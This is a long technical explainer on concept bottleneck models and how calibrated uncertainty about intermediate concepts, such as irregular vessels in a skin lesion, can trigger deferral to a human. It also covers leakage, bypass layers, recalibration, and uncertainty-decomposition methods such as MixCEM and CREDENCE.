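# Calibrated uncertainty on intermediate concepts as a trigger for human deferral

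## Concepts, calibration and deferral: the basic ideas

Deferral on intermediate concepts divides work between an AI system and a person. The system estimates a few facts that a person would recognise, such as whether a mole has irregular blood vessels, and bases its decision on them. When it is too uncertain about one of those facts, it asks a person and uses the answer in its decision. This works only if the system is more uncertain about the facts it is more likely to get wrong.

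### Models that predict through concepts

A *concept* is a human-recognisable fact that a model estimates on the way to its decision. Most image classifiers go straight from pixels to diagnosis. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave the alternative its name and its modern form. A concept bottleneck model has two parts. The concept detector, *g*, estimates each concept from an input *x*, and a second part, *f*, predicts the outcome from those estimates alone, so the prediction is *f*(*g*(*x*)). One example in the paper uses ten concepts, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, to grade arthritis from a knee x-ray. Another uses 112 attributes, such as wing colour, to identify which of 200 bird species is in a photograph.

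*Classification with Conceptual Safeguards* (Joren, Marx and Ustun, 2024) illustrates the design with a skin-lesion classifier. For one photograph, the concept detector gives a probability of 10 per cent for pigmentation, 30 per cent for irregular vessels and 70 per cent for dots. The second part uses these to compute a 62 per cent probability of melanoma. The system answers only when it is at least 90 per cent confident, so here it abstains. A person then looks at the picture and reports that it shows dots but no irregular vessels. The system sets dots to 100 per cent and irregular vessels to 0, leaves pigmentation at 10, and recomputes. The probability of melanoma rises to 95 per cent, so the system answers.

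An *intervention* replaces a predicted concept value with the value a person believes is right. In the melanoma example, both answers matched the values the detector had already rated more likely, and the gain came from removing doubt. In other cases, the person corrects a wrong estimate. Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections on the knee x-rays, where supplying the true values of two concepts cut the root-mean-square error from above 0.4 to about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 3. Their simulated expert never made a mistake, so the result measures the benefit of correct answers but not how often real people give them.

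An intervention changes a value inside the model but does not change the patient. In an example from Koh and colleagues, knee swelling may predict arthritis without causing it, and correcting the model's estimate of swelling can still improve its prediction.

The design also extends beyond images. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring What Matters* that "typed decision models" share it. In these models, a developer writes a list of questions, which are the concepts. A language model picks one of the permitted answers to each question, and a preset rule turns the answers into a verdict, such as whether a software agent may take its next step.

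### Calibration

A system that asks for help when its confidence is low needs reliable confidence figures. *Calibration* is the agreement between stated probability and observed frequency. If *p* is the probability a detector assigns to a concept being present, and *c* equals 1 when the concept is present, the detector is calibrated when Pr(*c* = 1 | *p* = *t*) = *t* for every value *t*. To check this, one groups images that received roughly the same probability, determines whether the concept is present in each, and compares the fraction that contain it with the stated probability. The table gives invented figures for two detectors of irregular vessels.

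| Stated probability | Observed frequency, detector A | Observed frequency, detector B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 24% |
| 30% | 29% | 38% |
| 70% | 71% | 61% |
| 90% | 89% | 72% |

Detector A is close to calibrated. Detector B is overconfident, since its stated probabilities are closer to 0 or 100 per cent than they should be. Suppose a clinic sends the question to a dermatologist only when the stated probability is between 20 and 80 per cent. Nobody then checks the images in the bottom row. Detector A is wrong about 11 in every 100 of those images and detector B is wrong about 28, although both gave the same probability.

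A detector can be well calibrated without being useful. If 30 per cent of all lesions have irregular vessels, a detector that outputs 30 per cent for every photograph is perfectly calibrated but does not help choose which photographs to ask a human about. Calibration is also an average over a group of cases, so it can hold for all patients together but fail for some of them.

### Ambiguous inputs and missing knowledge

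A middling probability can have two causes. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that assigns 60 per cent to the concept "service is positive" for a line from a restaurant review, "The waiter was efficient, I suppose". The model may have met few such hedged phrases in training, in which case its uncertainty is *epistemic*, meaning that it comes from a lack of knowledge. Or the sentence may be so ambivalent that competent readers would disagree about it, and more training data would not resolve the uncertainty. Uncertainty from an ambiguous or noisy input is *aleatoric*. For the skin classifier, a lesion type that was rare in the training images would produce epistemic uncertainty, and glare that hides the vessels would produce aleatoric uncertainty.

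Mukherjee and colleagues recommend collecting more data where epistemic uncertainty is high, human review where aleatoric uncertainty is high, and abstention or escalation where both are. That advice needs some adjustment when a patient is waiting. New data improves the next version of the model, but a dermatologist who knows the unfamiliar pattern can settle the question today, so high epistemic uncertainty is also a good reason to ask her. If the photograph is blurred, the dermatologist sees the same blur, so her answer adds most when she can get more information than the model had by examining the patient or taking a second picture. *JUCAL* (2026) makes the more general point that measuring additional features can reduce uncertainty that people often describe as irreducible.

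*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) uses a small example to disprove the common textbook definition of epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data removes. Every training case is of one type, and its label is a coin flip. The task is to predict the label of a second type, which depends on a hidden fact that the first type carries no information about. Adding more cases of the first type therefore doesn't reduce the uncertainty, though a single case of the second type would remove it. Similarly, a clinic that photographs only pale skin may learn little about how vessels look on dark skin by photographing more of its own patients. Young also shows that disagreement among separately trained copies of a model, a common measure of epistemic uncertainty, can shrink to zero while the real uncertainty remains.

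The definitions of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are still unsettled. *Position* (2025), a critique of this two-way split, describes a case in which only two candidate models remain and they completely contradict each other. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its highest if measured by how much the models disagree, but near zero if measured by how many models remain. The split is therefore more reliable as a way to ask what would help (more data, a better image, a person) than as an exact measurement.

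Some errors fit neither category in practice. *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) warns that a concept detector may learn a shortcut instead of the intended concept. For example, if photographs of lesions with irregular vessels included a ruler more often than other photographs, a detector could learn to respond to rulers. It would then be confidently wrong whenever a ruler lay beside a harmless mole.

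### Distribution shift

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the data developers used to train and calibrate a system and the data it receives in use. There are two main kinds. The inputs may change while their relation to the concepts stays the same, as when a clinic buys a new camera or begins to see older patients. Or that relation may itself change, so that the same image has a different concept value, for instance because a second hospital applies the term "irregular" more strictly.

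The two kinds damage calibration differently. If only the inputs change, a detector whose probability was exactly right for each image would stay calibrated. Real detectors are right on average over a certain mix of images because they overstate the probability for some and understate it for others, and these errors no longer cancel when the mix changes. If the relation changes, even the exact detector becomes wrong.

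Koh and colleagues tested a change of inputs by pasting birds onto new backgrounds. They gave each species its own kind of background in training, then shuffled the backgrounds among species at test time. The end-to-end model misidentified 63 per cent of the birds and the bottleneck models 48 to 50 per cent. A given wing colour occurs in several species, and therefore against several backgrounds, so the background is a poor clue to wing colour. The bottleneck models still got about 7 per cent of concept estimates wrong, compared with about 3 per cent on ordinary photographs. Koh and colleagues add that an arbitrary set of concepts would not necessarily bring the same benefit.

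In real data the two kinds of shift are hard to separate. *Multi-Dataset Diagnostic Utility of Clinical Visual Concepts in AI Systems for Dermatology* (Wermelinger, Lionetti and colleagues, 2026) merges four skin datasets and notes that such collections differ in both their patients and local annotation practice. The concept "blue" never appears in the labels of a dataset from South India, while 97 per cent of its occurrences come from another source that includes microscope and dermatoscope images. Differences in patients, instruments or labelling habits could each produce that pattern, and the counts do not show which did.

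### Why ask about a concept

When a system is unsure, it could hand over the whole decision or ask a person about a concept, which is a narrower question about one feature of the case. For example, a driverless car's remote operator might need to judge only whether a school bus has its stop signals on. The narrower question may also need less expertise. Joren and colleagues observe that someone who cannot identify a red-faced cormorant may well be able to confirm that a bird has red wings. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) states that correcting concepts helps when a concept is easier to judge than the outcome.

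The person can also see why the system is requesting help. If the request is "Are these vessels irregular?" rather than just "please diagnose", they know which concept is uncertain. Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues (2025), in *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models*, built a system that can defer on a single concept or on the final decision, and used the concepts to explain why it had deferred a final decision. They also dropped the assumption that the person is always right.

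Experiments with people support the case for concepts under some conditions. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, ran two studies with a total of 705 lay participants. In the first, people told two sparrow species apart using six visible features. Those who could edit the model's estimates of these features changed 33 per cent of the wrong estimates and 5 per cent of the right ones. They classified 88 per cent of birds correctly when they made a change, against 79 per cent when they made none. In the second, people judged whether emails were fraudulent, using vaguer concepts such as "time pressure". They again changed wrong estimates more often than right ones (22 against 9 per cent), but were no more accurate when they made changes. In both studies, about a third of those who could edit concepts never did so.

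In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) gave 12 clinicians with expertise in dermatology a concept bottleneck model for skin images, and 104 other people a similar model for the card game Blackjack. Concepts made people agree more with the model without significantly improving accuracy. All the clinicians saw concepts and could edit them, so the dermatology part of the study cannot separate the effect of concepts from the effect of having any AI advice.

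Participants in all these studies chose which concepts to check. The results are evidence about how well people correct concepts, but not much about a system that chooses the concepts for them.

### What concepts cost

Someone has to label the concepts before a detector can learn them. Skirzyński and colleagues note that annotation costs *m* times as much with *m* concepts. Derm7pt, a standard source for melanoma work, has 2,022 images and seven concepts. Wermelinger and colleagues reached 20,411 records only by pooling sources and having a language model extract concepts from captions in two of them. Good concepts can partly offset the cost of annotation by reducing the amount of training data needed. On the knee x-rays, one of Koh and colleagues' bottleneck models matched the end-to-end model with about a quarter of the training data.

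Accuracy may also suffer, and the loss depends on the task. Koh and colleagues found no loss on knee x-rays. On bird photographs, the end-to-end model had an error rate of 17.5 per cent, and the bottleneck models had error rates of 20 to 24 per cent, depending on the training method. Wermelinger and colleagues sorted skin cases into nine groups of disease, using either 48 concepts or features taken directly from the images. The concepts had a ROC-AUC of 0.856 and the image features 0.891, where ROC-AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random case of a disease above a random case without it. The concept values came from human annotations and captions, so errors by an image-based detector did not contribute to the gap.

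Missing concepts also limit which of a model's errors a person can correct. Skirzyński and colleagues built an artificial task in which a model sorts pictures of robots into two types by their body parts. An end-to-end network reached 88 per cent accuracy. A bottleneck model with the right concepts began at 84.5 per cent and rose to 92 per cent once a simulated person had corrected every concept. When the concept list omitted some of the foot shapes in the test pictures, the model stayed below the end-to-end network even after every correction, because the simulated person could not correct the missing concepts.

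### From a wrong estimate to a changed decision

For deferral on a concept to prevent a mistake, five things have to happen in order:

1. The concept estimate goes wrong. The detector gives irregular vessels a probability of 30 per cent on a lesion that has them.
2. The uncertainty shows it. The figure is 30 per cent and not 2, so the system has grounds to ask.
3. The request goes out in time, before the clinic sends the patient home.
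4. The person answers correctly.
5. The answer changes the action. The corrected value carries enough weight in the second part of the model to alter the diagnosis.

Losses accumulate along the chain. If each of the last four steps succeeds 90% of the time when the step before it succeeds, the system repairs about 66 of every 100 wrong estimates that matter. A failure at the second step is the hardest to notice, because a wrong estimate made with high confidence triggers no request.

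Average success rates can mislead as well, because the cases that reach a person are not a random sample. Skirzyński and colleagues compared two sources of corrections in the robot task, a simulated expert and a language model, each right about 80 per cent of the time. The expert's answers recovered 42 per cent of the improvement that perfect answers would have brought, while the language model's recovered only 11 per cent. The language model did no better than chance at judging whether a robot had knees, the concept that most often needed correcting.

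## Building the model so that a person's correction takes effect

A dermatologist's answer about vessels can improve the diagnosis only if the outcome predictor (the second part of the model, *f*) has learned to use it well. Developers determine this in advance by how they train the two parts and by whether they let information from the image reach *f* in other ways.

### Three ways to train the two parts

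Koh and colleagues compared three methods. In *independent* training, the concept detector learns to predict concepts from images, and *f* separately learns to predict outcomes from the true concept values in the training labels. Only in use does *f* receive the detector's estimates. In *sequential* training, the developer trains the detector first and then trains *f* on its estimates, so *f* can adapt to the detector's usual mistakes. In *joint* training, both parts learn together by minimising

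outcome error + λ × concept error.

As the weight λ grows, the result approaches sequential training. When λ is zero, the model is an ordinary end-to-end network whose intermediate values are not trained to match the concepts.

Without corrections, joint training gave the best bird classifier, with an error rate of about 20 per cent against 24 per cent for the other two methods. On knee x-rays the methods hardly differed, with a root-mean-square error of 0.418 for joint and sequential training and 0.435 for independent training.

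Independent training handles corrections better because a correction sets a concept to exactly 0 or 1, the values an independently trained *f* has learned from. If a detector rarely goes above 0.7 for irregular vessels, even on lesions that plainly have them, a sequentially trained *f* learns to treat 0.7 as a yes. It has not been trained on the 1 that a correction supplies. Joint training can cause a worse problem, because the outcome error also changes the detector. The detector might come to output 0.71 for irregular vessels in melanomas and 0.64 for equally irregular vessels in harmless moles. The difference between these scores then carries part of the diagnosis, and a correction to 1 removes that information.

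This is an example of *leakage*, in which information reaches the outcome predictor without passing through the named concepts. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) looked for leakage in models with a single intermediate concept. The jointly trained model predicted the outcome better than that concept could explain, while the independent and sequential models did about as well as a predictor given the concept's true value. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) describes the same trade-off, in which joint training raises the starting accuracy but makes corrections less effective. However, *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022), which tested ways of choosing the concepts to correct, reports qualitatively similar results for independent and joint models.

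Leakage can also make a model perform worse after a person gives it the right answer. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) describes software agents that cook together in a simulated kitchen and choose their actions through jointly trained concepts. Replacing the agents' concept estimates with the true values slightly lowered their performance, so they must have been using something in the estimates besides the concepts.

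Deferral is another reason to use independent training. The system also uses the concept's probability to decide whether to ask a person, and joint training can distort that probability to better predict the outcome. Pugnana and colleagues train their deferring model independently because the mathematical guarantee behind their method holds only if errors on the outcome do not influence the concept detectors.

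### Incomplete concept sets and bypasses

Independent training works well if the concept set is *complete*, meaning that once the true concept values *C* are known, the input image *X* adds almost no information about the outcome *Y* (I(*Y*; *X* | *C*) ≈ 0).

Few real concept lists are close to complete. Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, deleted concepts to measure how much accuracy falls when the list is incomplete. With all 112 bird concepts, a plain, jointly trained bottleneck identified 71 per cent of the birds. With 22 concepts it identified 56 per cent, while an end-to-end network still identified 71 per cent. On photographs of 50 animal species, cutting the list from 85 concepts to nine lowered accuracy from 88 to 76 per cent. An independent model loses more accuracy because it lets the least extra information through. *In Defense of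 Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* reports 48 per cent accuracy for an independent model with 22 bird concepts.

Many newer designs recover the lost accuracy with a bypass, a deliberate route for information that the concepts miss. There are two common kinds:

- A *residual layer* runs beside the concepts and passes extra, unlabelled numbers from the image to *f*. A correction does not touch them.
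- A *concept embedding* represents each concept by a list of numbers (a vector) instead of a single probability. The model computes two vectors from the image, one for "present" and one for "absent", and blends them according to the concept's probability. A correction selects one of the two, but the selected vector still contains other information about the image.

With 22 bird concepts, an embedding model reached 74 per cent and a model with a residual layer 72.

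Whether such models still respond to correction depends on their training. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* argues that leakage is often necessary, because concept sets are usually incomplete. It also argues that leakage is harmless as long as the bypass carries what the concepts lack and the information about each concept sits in the part of the model that a correction changes. To encourage this, the paper adds a training penalty for errors in the predicted outcome that remain after every concept is set to its true value. Trained with this penalty, a model with 22 bird concepts and 500 extra numbers reached 73 per cent accuracy and gained more from corrections than the independent model did.

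The penalised model also used the concepts in much the same way as the independent one. On average across bird species, the two models shared 4.3 of the five inputs with the largest weights in *f*, about as many as two independent models trained from different random starts. Without the penalty, the overlap fell to 2.0.

That argument concerns a model after a person has corrected every concept, whereas a deferring system asks about only one or two. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), one of whom wrote the earlier defence of leakage, studied partial correction in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*. They drew 80 incomplete sets of 50 concepts from the bird data, trained models with residual layers and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. Models trained with the penalty for errors under full correction performed slightly better after full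 correction than before any correction. Yet in 91 per cent of the correction sequences, the average outcome error rose above its starting level at some point.

Their explanation is that *f* learns to use the concept estimates, including the detector's typical mistakes, together with the bypass. Correcting a concept while the bypass stays fixed can produce a combination of inputs that did not occur in training. The same can happen in a complete bottleneck if a person corrects one concept and leaves a closely related one wrong.

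Any rise counted as an increase, and most of these increases were small. Adding a second penalty, for corrections that raise the outcome error, cut the average size of the worst increase by 93 per cent and lowered the share of affected sequences to 51 per cent. Accuracy without corrections stayed at about 78 per cent. Developers who need a bypass have good reason to train with both penalties, although corrections made in random order may not resemble those a real system would request.

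### Leakage poisoning

A more serious problem appears when the images change. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues corrected concepts on changed images in six tasks: the bird and animal tasks, each with a full and a shortened concept list; a face-recognition task with six concepts; and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with 143 machine-generated concepts. The main change was "salt and pepper" noise, which sets up to 10 per cent of an image's colour values to their maximum or minimum. They simulated a person who is always right and randomly chose which concepts to correct, taking related concepts together where they were grouped.

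The table gives the percentage of birds that two of their models identified with the full concept list. The first model is a plain bottleneck, and the second has a residual layer.

| Concept groups corrected | Plain, clean images | Plain, noisy images | Residual, clean images | Residual, noisy images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0 | 14.4 | 71.8 | 4.3 |
| 20% | 80.4 | 38.3 | 76.3 | 9.8 |
| 40% | 90.4 | 77.6 | 80.6 | 18.7 |
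| 60% | 95.4 | 91.9 | 83.4 | 28.6 |
| 80% | 97.3 | 96.6 | 86.3 | 40.6 |
| All | 98.0 | 98.0 | 88.1 | 50.3 |

Once a person has supplied every concept, the plain bottleneck reaches the same accuracy on both kinds of image, because *f* receives only a list of zeros and ones that doesn't depend on the noise. The residual layer still carries numbers computed from the noisy image. Those numbers are unlike any that *f* was trained on, so they keep distorting the prediction even after every concept is right. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this *leakage poisoning*.

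Besides having a bypass, the residual model in the table has a much weaker concept detector than the other model, so a fairer comparison is with the same model without its residual layer. That version ended at about 84 per cent on both clean and noisy images, though results varied widely between runs. The residual layer raised the score by roughly 5 percentage points on clean images and lowered it by more than 30 on noisy ones. Concept embeddings showed the same pattern on CIFAR-10. After full correction, the embedding model scored 90.6 per cent on clean images and 75.3 per cent on noisy ones, against 89.3 per cent on both for the plain bottleneck. A residual layer also blocked correction in the robot task of Skirzyński and colleagues.

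The bottom row of the table makes the plain bottleneck look better than it should, because all birds of a species share the same concept labels in this dataset, so supplying every concept nearly identifies the species. The second row is closer to a system that asks a few questions. In that row, correcting about six of the 28 groups brought the plain model from 14 to 38 per cent on noisy images. For such a system, correction repairs part of the damage from a shift, and a person may do better to take over the whole decision.

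Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues turn the finding into a requirement, *bounded intervenability*. For any input and any set of corrected concepts, the model should be at least as accurate as the best classifier that sees only the person's answers. If *S* is the set of corrected concepts and *c_S* their true values, the minimum accuracy is the average of Pr(*y* | *c_S*), the probability of the correct outcome given those answers alone. Below that level, predictions would be more accurate if they ignored the image and used only the person's answers. The requirement conflicts with the purpose of a bypass, which is to keep passing on information from the image after a correction.

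### MixCEM: a bypass that closes when the detector is unsure

Their remedy builds on a second observation: concept estimates were markedly less certain on noisy bird photographs than on clean ones. They measured this with *entropy*, which for a concept of probability *p* is

H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

Entropy is 1 bit at *p* = 0.5 and falls to 0 as *p* approaches 0 or 1. High entropy can therefore be a sign that the input has shifted.

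MixCEM (short for Mixture of Concept Embeddings Model) uses this sign to control the bypass. Each concept has two fixed vectors, for "present" and "absent", which are the same for every image. It also has two residual vectors, which the network computes from the image at hand. The model then works as follows:

1. The detector estimates the concept's probability *p*.
2. The model multiplies each residual vector by 1 − H(*p*) and adds the result to the matching fixed vector.
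3. It blends the "present" and "absent" vectors in the proportions *p* and 1 − *p*, and passes the blend to *f*.
4. If a person answers, 1 or 0 replaces *p* in the blend, so *f* receives only the "present" or only the "absent" vector. The multiplier in step 2 still uses the detector's original estimate.

At *p* = 0.95 the entropy is about 0.29 bits, so 71 per cent of the residual gets through. At *p* = 0.8 only 28 per cent gets through, and at *p* = 0.6, where the entropy is about 0.97 bits, only 3 per cent does. If a person confirms a concept that the model put at 0.6, *f* therefore receives nearly the fixed "present" vector, much as in a plain bottleneck. If a clinic asks about concepts with probabilities between 20 and 80 per cent, at least 72 per cent of the residual is blocked for each one.

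The scheme fails when the detector is confidently wrong. Suppose a new camera makes irregular vessels look smooth, and the detector gives them a probability of 0.05. The entropy is 0.29 bits, the same as at 0.95, so 71 per cent of a residual computed from the unfamiliar image reaches *f*. The clinic's rule does not trigger a request either, because 5 per cent lies outside its range. The multiplier and the rule fail together because both depend on the same probability. Even if a dermatologist notices the mistake and corrects it, *f* receives the right fixed vector plus 71 per cent of the distorted residual. The multiplier is also calculated separately for each concept, so correcting an uncertain concept does not reduce the residuals of other concepts on which the detector is confident.

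Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues reduce this risk by calibrating the concept probabilities after training, which helped on noisy images for the shortened bird and animal lists. But they calibrated on familiar images, which does not guarantee sensible confidence on shifted ones. Training adds protection that does not depend on entropy. Its objective includes the outcome error of *f* when given only the fixed vectors and the true concepts, which resembles independent training. Training also drops residuals at random, so *f* learns to predict without them. Giving the fixed-vector term too little weight made corrections less effective on both clean and noisy images. The paper's ablations vary these training terms and the calibration but leave the entropy multiplier in place, so they do not show how much the multiplier contributes to the improvement.

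On the animal task with nine concepts, MixCEM correctly identified 17 per cent of noisy images without help and 84 per cent after full correction, up to 48 points more than the embedding model it builds on. It also did better than that model when images were blurred, rotated or reduced in resolution, and when street-number photographs replaced handwritten digits. Without corrections, its accuracy on clean images was never much more than 2 points below the embedding model's.

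Full correction doesn't undo all the damage from the shift. It brought MixCEM to 98 per cent on clean images of the same animals, 14 points higher than on noisy ones. On noisy CIFAR-10 images, MixCEM fell below the minimum that bounded intervenability requires, which Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues attribute to unreliable concept labels. A developer with a nearly complete concept list gains little from MixCEM and can use a plain, independently trained bottleneck. MixCEM is more useful when important concepts are missing and no one can add them.

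### Three checks before relying on corrections

1. Can a person verify the concept? In the CIFAR-10 experiments, a concept counted as present when a program scored the image's match to a phrase above the median for the whole dataset. Nobody can see in a photograph on which side of a median it falls. A concept that is clear in good images may also become unreadable in bad ones, and Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues list this among the cases where MixCEM may fail. Developers can check by showing people the images the system would send, including degraded ones, and comparing their answers with trusted labels.

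2. Does the decision depend on the concept? One test is to supply true values for one or two concepts at a time, as real requests would, and see whether decisions improve. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses another, which gives each training image the concept labels of a randomly chosen image and retrains the model. If predictions run only through the meaning of the concepts, accuracy should fall to chance, or 10 per cent with ten classes. Anything higher is leakage. A model that built its concepts from automatic image-text similarity scores leaked strongly.

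3. Does correcting the concept help on shifted data? Developers should repeat the second check on images from another camera, clinic or season, and compare the result with a simple classifier that sees only the corrected values. Clean images would not have exposed the fault in the residual bird model, since corrections raised its accuracy on them from 72 to 88 per cent.

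## Measuring and calibrating the uncertainty of each concept

A person's correction can help only if the system requests it, and that depends on a measure of the model's uncertainty about each concept. The simplest to obtain is the probability the detector already computes. Some systems convert this probability to entropy, but for a yes-or-no concept this adds nothing, because ranking images by entropy gives the same order as ranking them by how close their probability is to 50 per cent. Entropy is more useful for a concept with several values, such as leg colour, because it combines the probabilities of all the colours into one number.

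### Recalibrating a probability

Suppose a detector gives irregular vessels a probability of 0.9 in each of 200 images, and dermatologists find them in 150. The observed frequency is 75 per cent, so the *reliability gap* is 15 percentage points. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, since a sample of this size puts the true frequency between about 69 and 81 per cent. The clinic's system asks only when the probability is between 20 and 80 per cent, so it asks about none of these images and acts on 50 wrong estimates.

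Recalibration uses images with known concept values to correct the detector's probabilities. Two common methods work on the log-odds of a probability, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which are 0 at *p* = 0.5 and positive above it.

- *Temperature scaling* divides the log-odds by a single number *T*.
- *Platt scaling* multiplies them by one number, *a*, and adds another, *b*.

The log-odds of 0.9 are 2.20 and those of 0.75 are 1.10, so a temperature of 2 turns 0.9 into 0.75. It also moves the detector's other probabilities towards 50 per cent: 0.99 becomes 0.91, 0.7 becomes 0.60 and 0.1 becomes 0.25. The last change makes calibration worse if the detector's low probabilities were already right. Platt scaling can adjust high and low probabilities by different amounts. With *a* = 0.75 and *b* = −0.55, it turns 0.9 into 0.75 and leaves 0.1 unchanged. In practice, a developer chooses the values that make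 the known answers most probable across a whole set of labelled images, then tests the result on other labelled images.

After either correction, the 200 images fall inside the clinic's range and a dermatologist sees them all. But recalibration does not show which 50 are wrong, because images that shared a probability before still share one afterwards. Temperature scaling also keeps the order of uncertainty within a concept, so a clinic with time for only the 100 images on which the detector is least sure would pick the same 100 as before. If each concept has its own temperature, the order between concepts can change, and so can the concept the system asks about.

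### Checking concepts one at a time

Calibration averaged over all concepts can look good even when one concept is badly calibrated. If 111 of the 112 bird concepts had a reliability gap of 2 points and the last had a gap of 40, the average would be only 2.3. The badly calibrated concept might still be the one that distinguishes two similar species.

Checking each concept's calibration separately takes many labelled images. If *n* labelled images fall in one range of stated probability, and the concept is present in a fraction *q* of them, the 95 per cent margin of error on *q* is about 1.96 × √(*q*(1 − *q*)/*n*). Measuring a frequency near 75 per cent to within 5 points takes about 290 images, and to within 10 points about 70. Measuring the frequency to within 10 points in each of five ranges takes up to 480 images per concept.

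One image can be used to check several concepts, but few images get a high probability for a rare concept. If a detector gives a probability above 80 per cent for only one image in 50, a random sample must contain about 3,500 images to supply 70 in that range. A developer can avoid most of this work by grouping images by the detector's probability and sampling at random within each group. This does not bias the check, because it only compares images with similar probabilities. A second sample is still advisable for any concept that fails, because testing 112 well-calibrated concepts at the usual 5 per cent level would flag five or six of them by chance.

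Accuracy is easier to check than calibration, but an accurate concept detector can still give misleading probabilities. *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models* tested each bird concept for balanced accuracy, the average of a detector's accuracy on images with the concept and on images without it. A detector that always answers "absent" scores 0.5. All 112 concepts passed the minimum of 0.6, with a mean of 0.91. *Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026) trained a bottleneck on the full set of bird labels and found a concept ROC-AUC of 0.97, so it was good at ranking images by how likely they were to show a concept. Its calibration error was nevertheless 0.32. The paper computes this error by sorting the images by stated probability, keeping a running total of the differences between probability and outcome, and recording how far the total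 strays from zero.

### Using more than one estimate

A developer can learn more about a concept's uncertainty by training several detectors and comparing their outputs. *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models* gives an example in which five detectors assigned "grey legs" probabilities of 0.02, 0.59, 0.97, 0.03 and 0.99 to a photograph of a groove-billed ani. The average probability is 0.52, which has an entropy of almost 1 bit, but the average entropy of the five separate probabilities is only 0.32 bits. The other 0.68 bits come from disagreement between the detectors, the usual measure of epistemic uncertainty. If all five detectors had given 0.52, the total entropy would be the same but there would be no disagreement, which would suggest that the picture is ambiguous.

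The model identified the bird as a shiny cowbird, another dark species. To see how much the legs mattered, the researchers gave all five detectors the average value for that concept and recalculated their disagreement about the species. Disagreement fell by one of the largest amounts for any single concept. Over the whole test set, images with more disagreement about concepts also had more disagreement about species (a correlation of about 0.9). Predictions with more disagreement about species were more often wrong.

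*Probabilistic* concept bottleneck models obtain a spread from a single network by learning a distribution of possible vectors for each concept and sampling from it. Skirzyński and colleagues found that when one such model's detector cannot recognise a concept, the vectors for "present" and "absent" become nearly identical. A person's answer then changes almost nothing, even though the model needs help with that concept.

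Vandenhirtz and colleagues introduced stochastic concept bottleneck models in 2024, and *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) extends them. These models also estimate how concepts vary together. If a person confirms a black wing, the model can raise its probability for a black back. This makes the estimation problem larger, since 112 concepts form 6,216 pairs.

*Credal* models output a range of probabilities for each concept, such as 0.6 to 0.8. The width of the range can carry information that a single probability lacks. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (Manchingal, 2025) found, in experiments on small photographs in ten classes, that entropy closely followed a model's confidence, while the imprecision of a credal prediction was almost unrelated to confidence.

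Mukherjee and colleagues compared several of these methods on restaurant reviews. The table's last column gives the correlation between a model's uncertainty and errors in its final predictions.

| Estimate | Running time | What raises it | Correlation with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of one detector | 1× | Doubt of either kind | 0.12 |
| Probabilistic concept vectors | Several samples per input | A wide learned distribution | 0.16 |
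| One detector run 50 times with random units switched off | 50× | Answers that depend on a few units | 0.17 |
| Five separate models | 5× | Disagreement between models | 0.19 |
| CREDENCE, a credal model | 1.4× | Disagreement between five small heads | 0.29 |

All the correlations are modest. They also concern wrong verdicts, whereas deferring one concept to a human requires detecting when that concept is wrong.

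### CREDENCE: separating ignorance from ambiguity

CREDENCE, the model Mukherjee and colleagues propose, takes its two measures of uncertainty from different parts of the network. A pretrained language model with fixed weights processes the text, and five small add-on networks, or heads, each estimate every concept. The lowest and highest estimates form the credal range, and the variance among the five is the epistemic measure. A separate head supplies the aleatoric measure by predicting how ambiguous a text is. It learns this from cases in which human annotators disagreed or could not tell.

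The heads are useful only if they differ. Mukherjee and colleagues gave them different capacities, dropout rates and ways of summarising the text. When the heads had identical settings, the correlation between their disagreement and errors fell from 0.29 to 0.09. Adding heads helped much less than varying them, as the correlation reached only 0.31 with 15 heads.

The outcome predictor is linear, so the concept ranges also give an exact range for its score. The lowest score uses the bottom of the range for each concept with a positive weight and the top for each with a negative weight. Even if the score range is narrow, a person's answer could still change the outcome, because it sets the concept to 0 or 1, which may lie well outside that concept's range.

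In the restaurant data, the concepts are food, service, ambiance and noise, and annotators marked 52 per cent of the labels "unknown". The aleatoric measure had a correlation of 0.785 with how often they chose "unknown", compared with 0.356 for the best competing method. Most of that advantage comes from training on the annotators' doubts. Without the head trained on those doubts, CREDENCE also scored 0.356, while a version that estimated ambiguity without such labels reached 0.523. The epistemic measure worked less well on a harder task with 28 emotions, where its correlation with errors was 0.07.

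Mukherjee and colleagues then split the reviews at the median of each measure and applied their advice on when to collect data, ask a person or abstain.

| Disagreement between heads | Predicted ambiguity | Recommended action | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Automate | 78.8% |
| High | Low | Collect training data | 56.6% |
| Low | High | Send to human review | 85.7% |
| High | High | Abstain or escalate | 65.3% |

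These actions are a poor guide for a system that defers to prevent mistakes, because the model was wrong more often on the reviews it would automate (21 per cent) than on those it would send to a person (14 per cent). It did worst on the group marked for data collection, which includes reviews that a person would find easy, such as one that praises the lobster and calls the service terrible.

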